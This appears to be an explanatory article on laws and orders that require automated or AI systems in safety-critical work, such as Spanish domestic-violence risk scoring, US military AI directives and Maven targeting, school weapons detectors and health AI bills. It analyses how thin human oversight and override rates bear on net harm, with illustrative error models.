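# Required Use of AI in Safety-Critical Settings and the Effect of Thin Human Oversight

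## What counts as a mandate, an automated system and thin oversight

Governments, armed forces, hospitals and insurers sometimes require their staff to use an automated system in work where a mistake can kill someone. A person usually keeps the power to correct the system, but may have little time, information or authority to do so. Whether such requirements cause more harm than they prevent is disputed, and Spanish policing is one example. *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order of the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the security department of Spain's interior ministry, requires police officers to fill in a standard form when they handle a report of violence against a woman by her partner or former partner. Software called VioGén-2 turns the answers into one of four risk levels, which determines what protection the police must give her. The officer must finish the assessment before the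 woman leaves the station. The officer makes the final decision, and may raise the level but not lower it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study of an earlier version, in which officers kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

### The terms

A *mandate* is a law, order or workplace rule that requires people to use an automated system or puts them at a disadvantage for not using it. An *automated decision system* is software that makes or recommends a decision about a case, whether it runs on fixed rules, a statistical score or modern AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses an equally broad definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Spanish police have used successive versions of the VioGén tool since 2007, but a definition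 limited to systems that learn would exclude VioGén-2, which uses no machine learning and has fixed cut-off points.

An *automatic safety device*, such as automatic braking, is a machine function that acts, or gives a binding instruction, to prevent an accident. A *safety-critical setting* is work in which a wrong decision can cause death or serious injury. Some well-documented examples of poor checking come from job centres and recruitment, which fall outside that definition. They can help explain how checking fails, but can't be used to estimate how many people die when it does.

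*Human oversight* is checking by a person who can correct, overrule or stop the system. An *override* is that person's decision to depart from what the system recommends or does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer's presence is not evidence that oversight is effective. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the UK's data protection statute that Parliament has since rewritten, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

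*Thin oversight* exists on paper but lacks the time, staff, information, skill or authority to catch errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to see when to intervene, be in a fit state to do the job (a reviewer at the end of a double shift may not be), and intend to do it properly. If any one of these is missing, the others do little good.

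*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine misses, when other evidence shows the machine is wrong. The EU's AI Act uses the term for over-reliance on output. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of that tendency. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full. EU lawmakers have postponed the requirement for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

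### Degrees of compulsion

A mandate can be a statute that requires a particular device. The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required US railways to install positive train control, which brakes a train when the driver fails to, on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic cargoes. A mandate can also be an order to adopt a system by a set date. The Spanish secretary of state signed the VioGén-2 instruction on 15 January 2025, and it took effect on 30 June, so police forces had under six months to change over.

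A workplace rule can penalise staff for departing from a system's output. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. Financial incentives can have a similar effect without any prohibition. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records that met federal criteria, including automated prompts to clinicians, and later cut Medicare payments to hospitals that had not. Liability may also discourage doctors from dismissing a warning if they expect to have to explain the choice in court.

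These examples involve two different obligations, running a system and following its output. Spanish officers must run the score but may raise it. In some Polish offices, advisers effectively had to both run the system and follow it. The difference affects harm because people who only have to run a system can still catch its errors, while people who must follow it cannot, regardless of their job description. The Spanish rule also shows that a power to override may cover only some errors, since officers cannot lower a score that is too high and draws patrols away from someone else.

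### Where the person stands

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by whether a decision can take effect without the person. Someone who must approve each case is a gate: no approval, no decision. Someone who monitors a running system and can step in is a switch, and there silence lets the decision through. A reviewer who reads logs or totals afterwards can alter how the system treats future cases, but cannot rescue the one already decided. (They also describe people who set limits in advance, for instance by adjusting how sensitive an emergency brake is.)

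*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of every case as the strongest arrangement, but warns that it is also the slowest and decays into rubber-stamping as volume rises. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), an approval step that people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. Monitoring can involve long stretches of passive watching, which people do badly, and some machines act too fast for anyone to intervene. A driver, for example, cannot veto an emergency brake as it fires. Later review comes too late to help the individual, but it can reveal a slow decline in accuracy that nobody would notice one case at a time.

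Real jobs combine these roles. The Spanish officer is a gate because no score exists until someone completes the form. Once the software has assigned a level, the officer is closer to a monitor, because the level stands unless the officer acts.

### Five signs of thin oversight

The simplest measure of thin oversight is the time a reviewer has for each case. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found that approach ineffective and frustrating. The researchers chose the time limit, so the exercise is not evidence of how much time reviewers get in ordinary workplaces. No single threshold would suit every task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

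Cases per reviewer is a separate matter, because a person can have time for the initial decision but none for the follow-up. A police union told the New York Times that one officer works with more than 100 victims in some parts of Spain (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, republished in The Star, 2024). The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that reviewers do no other tasks while they review.

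The override rate is the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the system's output. It is simple to calculate from a log but easy to misread, so it needs separate discussion.

Reviewers need access to the underlying evidence to form a view of the case rather than only of the score. Polish advisers saw results in a form that made it hard to judge whether the results fitted the person they were advising. But access is not enough if reviewers don't use it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a recruiting manager who can see every candidate's answers, but reads those of candidates the software has marked green and only glances at the candidates marked red before rejecting them. An inspector should therefore ask which evidence reviewers actually open, as well as which evidence is available to them.

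The treatment of staff who overrule the system is the hardest of the five to see from outside. They may be punished openly, or discouraged by productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues list among the pressures that undermine oversight. Reviewers may also hold back for fear that the system will turn out to have been right. An assessor can look at appraisal forms and disciplinary files, and check whether an operator can halt the whole system without reprisal, which is an item on the EDPS checklist.

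### What an override rate means

Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, and they wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct outputs. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

One observed number depends on three unknown ones, so very different offices can report the same figure. Take 1,000 cases and an override rate of 5 per cent:

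| | System's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, attentive reviewers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, reviewers who catch a quarter of errors | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Poor system, reviewers who overrule at random | 200 | 10 | 40 | 190 |

The algorithm may be making the decision in Spain, as Eticas Foundation infers from the 95 per cent acceptance rate in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, but the rate cannot establish this common interpretation. Officers who examined every case carefully and agreed with the score 95 times in 100 would produce the same rate. The rate also misses some disagreement, because the one-way rule means officers cannot override a score they think is too high. The ICO's recruiting example supports a conclusion about rubber-stamping much better, because it rests on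 what the manager did with the files.

A high correction rate is also hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent correction does not amount to good oversight, and recommends considering the rate alongside reviewers' reasons, the time they spent and a close review of individual cases. The EDPS goes further and considers a system that needs frequent intervention unfit for use until its owners fix it.

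To separate the three unknowns, managers can plant known errors among the live cases, where that is safe, and count how many reviewers find, which gives an estimate of *c*. They can have an independent expert re-examine a sample of cases in which reviewer and machine agreed, because missed errors are among those cases and don't appear in a log of overrides. They can also ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the output. Langer and colleagues favour some mix of checklists and tests of this kind, but acknowledge that tests are expensive, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that some outputs have no agreed right answer to test against.

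### System error, oversight failure and net harm

People who argue about required systems often conflate three claims: that the system made errors, that people failed to catch them, and that the mandate increased total harm. The third claim is about *net harm*, which is the harm under the mandate minus the harm that would have occurred without it.

System error, failed oversight and net harm don't always occur together. Suppose wrong decisions killed 30 of every 10,000 patients before a mandate and kill 20 after it, and that in 12 of those 20 deaths the software was wrong and a reviewer with more time would have noticed. The system erred and oversight failed, but net harm is 20 − 30, or −10, so the mandate saved ten lives. Proper staffing would have saved up to 12 more. Thin oversight is therefore deadly compared with the same mandate done well, even though the mandate is better than nothing.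 Conversely, a fairly accurate system does net harm if it replaces people who were more accurate.

To show that a system made an error, researchers need to match its outputs with what later happened, usually using administrative records, or reconstruct one failure technically. Errors in risk scores are harder to show. VioGén rated Lobna Hemid at low risk seven weeks before her husband killed her in 2022, but a low risk still allows for some deaths, so one death cannot prove the probability wrong, though a pattern across many women could. Even then, the score affects the outcome it predicts. If a woman rated at high risk comes to no harm, the alarm may have been false or the police protection may have worked.

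Showing that oversight failed requires evidence of what reviewers did and what they could have known. That evidence can come from logs and investigators' interviews in real workplaces, or from laboratory experiments with planted errors, where conditions are artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that only a little of it follows people at work.

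Assessing net harm means comparing outcomes under a mandate with what would have happened without it. Randomised field trials come closest to this comparison, but they often test the effect of giving staff a tool rather than requiring them to use it. Before-and-after studies can examine the mandate itself, but the changes they find may have had other causes. Legal texts establish only what people must do, and theory can identify the conditions under which a mandate would increase harm but can't show that those conditions hold anywhere.

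The New York Times counted how many murdered Spanish women had received low risk scores from VioGén. The interior ministry replied that such a count gives no accurate picture of the system's effectiveness, since some killings came more than a year after the first assessment and others were committed by a different partner. The reply is sound as a point about net harm, but it also weakens the ministry's own claim that VioGén's reduction of violence was an "incontestable fact". Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised the programme from the start, told AlgorithmWatch that it is impossible to know how many lives it has saved. Official investigations are limited in a similar way. They begin from a disaster, so they can establish in detail what the software got wrong and who failed to notice, but they don't examine the deaths that the same system prevented.

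## Orders and laws that require use, and the case for and against them

Between January and June 2026, the US government issued three orders meant to speed up its armed forces' use of AI. Most of the duties fall on procurement officials, programme managers and suppliers. The published wording does not require commanders to accept a system's recommendations, although some rules make it expensive or impractical to work without AI.

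### The January strategy memorandum

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, directs the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under one deadline, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, should get new models to troops within 30 days of public release. The CDAO must agree a delivery schedule with AI companies and treat speed of delivery as a main purchasing criterion. This deadline does not require commanders to use the models.

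Every military department, combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as transport) and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three AI projects to pursue. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems are referred to the Pentagon's cost assessors for "resourcing adjustment", which presumably means a smaller budget. Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and made those measures the main basis for future funding. The rule on exercises is a mandate for the officers who plan them, because leaving AI out can cost money, but it does not cover decisions in combat.

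Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between a system's behaviour and what people intend, and on that reading Hegseth accepts that some systems will misbehave. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices. The sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant only that departments should not wait for one another. He did not define the term in the memorandum or estimate either risk.

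He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with contracting and hiring, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech three days later, he said that barriers, including testing, "are now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memorandum does not contain that phrase. Under this framing, an official who asks for another month of testing appears to be adding risk and has to justify the request. The public text has no instruction on who should check a model's output or how much time they should get.

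Suppliers face the strictest requirement. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) warned contractors that this would conflict with common commercial safety limits. By the summer, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was already in such a conflict. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, and Hegseth refused. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the company sued after President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude.

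### The Maven memo

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map, picks out possible targets and recommends weapons for them. On 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a "program of record" by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, weapons and decision-makers across all the services.) Feinberg also wanted the system to be used more widely, through "enterprise-wide integration".

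The memo contains almost two dozen instructions, and those made public are administrative. They move Maven's management to the CDAO and its contracts to an Army agreement. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and "clear lines of accountability". He also let officials extend the deadlines if a step would harm delivery of Maven to troops. None of the reported instructions requires a commander to use Maven or follow its output. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

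But people can lose the option of working without a system even when nobody orders them to use it. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate IT systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. An analyst whose old software is gone has little choice but to use the replacement. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October and encouraged each to appoint someone to lead the work. But it had also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so a Marine who must file such a report has to use Maven, though only to enter information and not to accept a target.

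How the military uses Maven matters more for human oversight than its budget status. Terrill writes that defence officials told reporters they had used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign. That is about one target every three minutes. Many people were working in parallel, so this rate does not show how long any one of them had to check a target. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the new status could in theory lead commands to direct strikes from Maven itself, which the official called "a big deal". Until now, the official said, Maven had proposed targets and passed them to people for review.

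### The June presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Under the new memorandum's adoption clause, agencies "shall accelerate AI adoption" by finding missions where AI can improve their work and by removing "unnecessary barriers". They must also make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff "without delay". These are duties to supply tools, and the clause does not require an agency to use AI in a mission where the agency finds it unhelpful.

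The assurance clause is stricter than anything in Hegseth's memorandum. Agencies must test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the Biden administration had sent frontier models, the most capable ones, to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump has brought testing inside the security agencies and made assurance a contract term. It is unclear from the two texts whether Hegseth's board could waive a test that NSPM-11 calls for.

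Trump defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. This is a property of the equipment, so a system could meet the definition even with thin human oversight.

Under the accountability clause, commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" only for not using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and for respecting constitutional rights and privacy. The clause does not list mistaken strikes, although commanders still answer for those under existing military law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called even the protection of rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

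As in January, the penalties apply to companies. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and exceptions can last no more than a year. Trump set no penalty for an officer who declines to use AI. He also ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

### Civilian bills

American legislators have written few civilian requirements to use AI, at least for hospitals and schools. Laws do require automatic braking in vehicles and trains, and Spain's 2025 order on domestic violence is a clear mandate in policing. State legislatures took up more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026 and had enacted 33 by the end of July, according to figures from the advisory firm Manatt Health cited in Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). The best-documented bills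 either permit AI or restrict it. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) describes an Iowa bill that would license fully autonomous AI to diagnose, treat and prescribe. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a bill in Congress that would let AI qualify as a prescriber where a state and the federal drugs regulator agree. By contrast, a bill that California's legislature passed in August would give a doctor or nurse the final say in a patient's care, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

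The closest thing to a health mandate is a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate health committee. It would direct the federal health department to expand AI in its internal work and would create a payment route to encourage wider use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The first provision would require civil servants to adopt AI, while the second would only give doctors and hospitals an incentive. Such incentives can later become penalties, as the previous decade's payments for electronic records did.

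Some state legislators have proposed making weapons screening compulsory in schools. Georgia's House Bill 1023 would have required every public school to screen people for weapons at its main entrance. The bill's sponsor, Chuck Efstration, represents the district that includes Apalachee High School, where a gunman killed four people in September 2024. The House passed the bill in February 2026, but it died on 2 April (BillTrack50, *GA HB1023*, 2026). Legislators in South Carolina and Rhode Island proposed similar bills, neither of which had reached a full vote by late March (Blad, *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, 2026).

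Georgia's bill was not strictly an AI mandate, because a school could have complied with an ordinary metal detector or a hand-held wand. The definition in Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 1023 (SUB)* covers any technology that finds weapons by "electronic, visual, or analytical means". Legislators still mostly discussed newer systems that combine AI software with cameras or electromagnetic sensors. The risk to life they had in mind was a shooting at a school without detectors. Warnings that a detector could itself fail came mainly from consultants, school officials and journalists.

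### The case for requiring use

Supporters of mandates rely on four premises, though few argue all of them: delay causes deaths, people make more mistakes without the system, voluntary adoption is slow and uneven, and rivals will adopt AI without waiting.

Daria Lezczynska, a student at Apalachee, made the case against delay when she said that detectors would have kept the gunman's rifle out of the hallways and "lives would have been saved", according to Los Angeles Times' *Georgia could become the first state to require weapon detection* (2026). She may well be right about a rifle carried through a screened door, but a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 shows why the argument does not automatically extend to AI. An AI system was scanning the school's video for visible guns when a student shot another student dead and then killed himself. The manufacturer told Undark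 for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) that the gun was never visible to the system's cameras. Critics of the district said a traditional metal detector would probably have found it. Delaying a system costs lives only if the system works, and Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI detection has stopped a shooting in a real school.

Robert Kruklitis, chief clinical officer of the Guthrie health system, made a similar claim about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which hours matter. He told Pennsylvania lawmakers that AI had improved detection and that his hospitals had seen "a considerable decrease in mortality", according to The Center Square's *AI infiltrates health care in Pa., but concerns and skepticism abound*. Testimony like this cannot separate the effect of the software from other changes in care over the same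 period. His hospitals had also chosen the technology, and he asked the state for pilot programmes to help others afford it, not for a mandate.

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, points to human error. In a public demonstration of Maven quoted by DefenseScoop, he said that analysts who stare at surveillance video for 16 hours a day "get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". But an analyst who no longer has to watch the video may still have to check the detections, and can be just as tired while doing so. Valerie Gaydos, a Republican legislator at the Pennsylvania hearing, warned that people also get lazy when technology can do the work for them, and that a clinician's over-reliance on AI could be fatal. Both remarks can be true, but Stanley's supports a mandate only if the same person makes fewer serious mistakes with the system than without it, and fatigue alone does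 not establish that.

The evidence on slow adoption is mixed. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the services needed a push because they had neglected training, maintenance and computing power for Maven while it was not yet a program of record. But she also said that Maven had spread so fast because it had so little structure, and that making it a program of record "wasn't necessary". Her second point is supported by how widely Maven was already used. It was in every combatant command when Feinberg's memo became public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and a Palantir executive had told Congress in 2024 that it had tens of thousands of users. The services had failed to provide the support around the software, including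 the training people need to notice its mistakes. An order to provide that support could strengthen human oversight without forcing anyone to use Maven.

A mandate alone doesn't help where adoption is uneven because money is short. Georgia's bill came with no new state funding, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia's school weapon detector bill faces funding backlash*. Cobb County has 109 schools, and a detector can cost $10,000 or more, so one AI detector at each school would have cost the district upwards of $1.1 million, not counting staff to watch the screens. Efstration's supporters replied that districts could use existing safety grants, but a Cobb County official told Blad that many districts had already committed those grants to school police. Those districts would have had to give up officers to pay for detectors, and any count of lives saved would have to account for any harm those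 officers had been preventing.

The military texts justify haste by pointing to rivals. Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". Trump asserts in NSPM-11 that competitors are deploying AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but names no country or system. If the premise holds, a hurried American system might cause less net harm than the alternative, which could be defeat by a faster enemy, with far more deaths than the system's own errors would cause. Nobody can measure that alternative, so the premise is hard to test and can justify almost any amount of haste. It also supports speed only when the resulting weapons work, because an untested system that fails in battle, or that an enemy can hack, gives the rival the advantage. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told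 a conference covered by the Associated Press that he can imagine AI choosing targets, but that people must first have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend".

### The case against

Many objectors accept that AI can help but oppose requiring it before anyone knows how well it performs where it must be used. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked whether 95 per cent accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm under test in a particular state, or 80, or 70. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said at an event that Tanner covered. A single percentage would not settle whether an algorithm is good enough, because it does not separate missed cases from false alarms, and staff numbers determine how many alarms a ward can handle. Supporters can reply that a mandate might include local testing, as NSPM-11 requires testing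 for military systems, but this answers the objection only if the testers can also delay the launch.

Weapons detectors can be a poor fit for schools, where they have mistaken notebooks, water bottles and instrument cases for weapons. Administrators can turn the sensitivity down, but then risk missing guns and knives, Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant in Ohio, told Blad. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through the detectors. Even supporters concede that frequent false alarms can make the staff who search bags less alert, so that they miss the few real weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. The consultant adds that states may pay for the machines at first but overlook the continuing cost of people to monitor them. A mandate that does not fund those people creates thin oversight directly, because it requires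 a school to install detectors but leaves the school to find staff to respond to the alarms.

The most favourable figures come from Atlanta, but they are hard to interpret. The city's schools found 32 guns in the year before they installed new detectors in 2021, and four in the current school year by the end of March 2026. Students may have stopped bringing guns because they expected detection, but a less sensitive system or more tired searchers would also find fewer guns. The second figure also covers only part of a school year, several years after the change.

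A separate objection is that mandates remove discretion, which would matter even if the required system worked well on average. In November 2026 Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off an experimental AI detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had agreed to help train the technology and could withdraw, but a law requiring a particular product would have removed that choice. Georgia's drafters largely avoided this problem, since a school could have replaced a poor AI system with a metal detector and still complied.

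Health workers worry more about discretion over individual patients. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill giving clinicians the final say. Hospitals, health plans and technology companies replied that its definition of AI was broad enough to cover tools already regulated and widely used. That reply concerns the bill's drafting and doesn't answer the nurses' point that someone at the bedside should be able to refuse. In Iowa, by contrast, a lobbyist for the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that autonomous AI could close gaps in care in underserved areas. If the realistic alternative to AI is no clinician at all, requiring a clinician for every decision may also cause deaths.

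Critics of the January memorandum focus on deadlines. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that success under Hegseth's strategy depends on how fast officials adopt and deploy technology, not on its reliability. This overstates the case a little, because Hegseth asked for measures of mission impact as well as usage, but he wanted monthly reports, and usage and speed are quicker to count. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the rush to make Maven a program of record had probably left security flaws, though this was a suspicion and the official had no test results to cite. The Pentagon's best answer is that Feinberg promised rigorous testing and NSPM-11 requires it. The Barrier Removal Board's decisions would be better evidence than either, because the critics are right if it waives trials under field conditions but not if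 it mostly waives duplicate paperwork.

The last objection is that a mandate can leave people to take the blame for decisions they no longer control. Dan Frankel, a Democrat who chairs the Pennsylvania House health committee, asked at the March hearing whether an AI developer carries any liability when something goes wrong. The question matters most where staff must use the developer's product and cannot choose another or go without. Palantir says people remain responsible for approving targets, but this is reassuring only if those people have time to examine each target and can refuse without penalty. Otherwise, it mainly establishes who will be blamed for a mistake. Defenders of military practice could reply that responsibility must rest with a person, and that a commander who expects to answer for a strike has a strong reason to check it. Both points are fair, but the commander may still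 lack the time to check, and the published wording of the three American orders sets no minimum time for review or maximum number of targets per reviewer.

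## How a mandate could raise or lower harm in theory

Whether a mandate does net harm depends on how often people make mistakes when they work alone, how often the system does, and how well people correct its errors. A small model shows how these quantities combine. Experiments have measured some of them, but all the figures in the worked examples below are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

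### A model of errors under a mandate

Let *h* be the share of cases that people get wrong when they work alone, and *a* the share that the system gets wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of the system's errors and wrongly overturn a share *w* of its correct outputs. (In the formula for the override rate, *e* and *f* stood for *a* and *w*.) Then:

errors under the mandate = *a* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*) × *w*

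The part before the plus sign is the system's errors that survive review, and the part after it is the errors reviewers introduce. If all errors are equally serious, the mandate does net harm when the total exceeds *h*.

Suppose staff working alone err in 10 per cent of cases. Under thin oversight, reviewers correct 5 per cent of the system's errors and never overturn a correct output. Under good oversight, they correct half the errors and overturn 2 per cent of correct outputs.

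| System's error rate | Errors with no checking | Errors with thin oversight | Errors with good oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 15% | 15.0% | 14.25% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 11.6% |

With a system that errs in 6 per cent of cases, thin oversight leaves 5.7 per cent of decisions wrong, far fewer than the 10 per cent that staff get wrong without the system. With a system that errs in 15 per cent of cases, thin oversight leaves 14.25 per cent wrong, which is worse than staff working alone. Good oversight of that same system reduces the error rate to 9.2 per cent, slightly below the rate for staff alone.

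The total equals *h* at the break-even point, where *a* = (*h* − *w*) ÷ (1 − *c* − *w*). This is about 10.5 per cent under thin oversight and 16.7 per cent under good oversight. Between those two error rates, the mandate does net harm only if oversight is thin. Below 10.5 per cent it reduces harm under either kind of oversight. Above 16.7 per cent it increases harm under either, so improving the software matters more than improving the reviewers. Review can also add errors when the system is very accurate. At a system error rate of 2 per cent, even good reviewers raise the total to 3 per cent, because they spoil more correct outputs than they catch errors.

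The value of *c* depends partly on which cases reviewers open. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI that flags mistakes in US food-benefit payments for staff to correct. Raising the staff's assumed success at correcting flagged errors from 60 to 100 per cent increased the number of jurisdictions that met an error target from 17 to 21. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors that the AI never flagged, brought 24 jurisdictions to the target even with success at 60 per cent. These errors involve money, but a nurse who responds only to alarms can similarly miss a patient whose condition doesn't trigger one.

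### What compulsion adds

A mandate affects only sites that would otherwise decline the system. Suppose staff at three hospitals each err in 10 per cent of cases. The same software errs in 5 per cent of cases at hospital A, 9 per cent at B and 16 per cent at C, perhaps because C has older scanners or different patients. If the hospitals know this and nobody will check the output, A and B adopt the software and C does not.

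| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A and B adopt, no checking | 5% | 9% | 10% | 8% |
| Mandate, no checking | 5% | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| A and B adopt, good oversight | 4.4% | 6.3% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Mandate, good oversight | 4.4% | 6.3% | 9.7% | 6.8% |

Without checking, the mandate cancels the entire gain from voluntary adoption. With good oversight, the average error rate under the mandate falls to 6.8 per cent, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the checking. Compulsion accounts for a tenth of a percentage point, and hospital C would have reason to adopt the AI anyway once it knew that good oversight would bring its error rate below 10 per cent. If every site knows its own error rates and cares only about avoiding errors, a mandate cannot do better than free choice, because each site already chooses the option with fewer errors.

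Hospitals may choose badly, however. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models doctors who earn a fee for each scan or test they review. They save time when software helps with a review but lose the fee when it replaces the review. If the lost fees eventually exceed the savings, doctors support AI at first and oppose it once it can work alone. Beyond that point, each improvement in the software widens the gap between actual adoption and what would be best for patients.

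The economists cite US radiology bodies, which in 2020 supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that reads scans without a doctor's confirmation. The economists do not claim to know the bodies' motive. The radiologists had argued that the AI's performance might vary between sites, which is a good reason for caution if some hospitals resemble C.

Payment can also spread a system that doesn't help. According to Fooken and colleagues, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms became more common after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found no gain in accuracy. Suppose hospital A refuses the software to protect its income, while B and C adopt it because an insurer pays. The average error rate without checking is then 11.7 per cent. A universal mandate would lower that rate, but a narrower rule, requiring the software only where local tests show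 that it makes fewer errors than the staff, would lower it further, to 8 per cent.

Staff also differ in ability. In a bargaining experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), some participants chose to bargain themselves rather than let an AI agent do it, and the researchers suspect that these were the abler bargainers. If the best clinicians decline a system for similar reasons, a mandate would harm their work most. A doctor who errs in 4 per cent of cases would make more errors by deferring to software that errs in 6 per cent, even if the average colleague would make fewer.

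A mandate may also lead staff to run a tool without using its output. *When Less Is More* (2026) reports that one firm opened an AI assistant to all its staff in March 2025, but few used it until the firm introduced a quota of 200 queries at the end of the month. First-time use then rose sharply. The researchers interpret this as people trying the tool, which may not mean they made it part of their work. Hospital staff who ran a system to meet a quota and ignored its output would still make errors at the rate *h*, and the mandate would only have taken up their time.

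### Relaxing the assumptions

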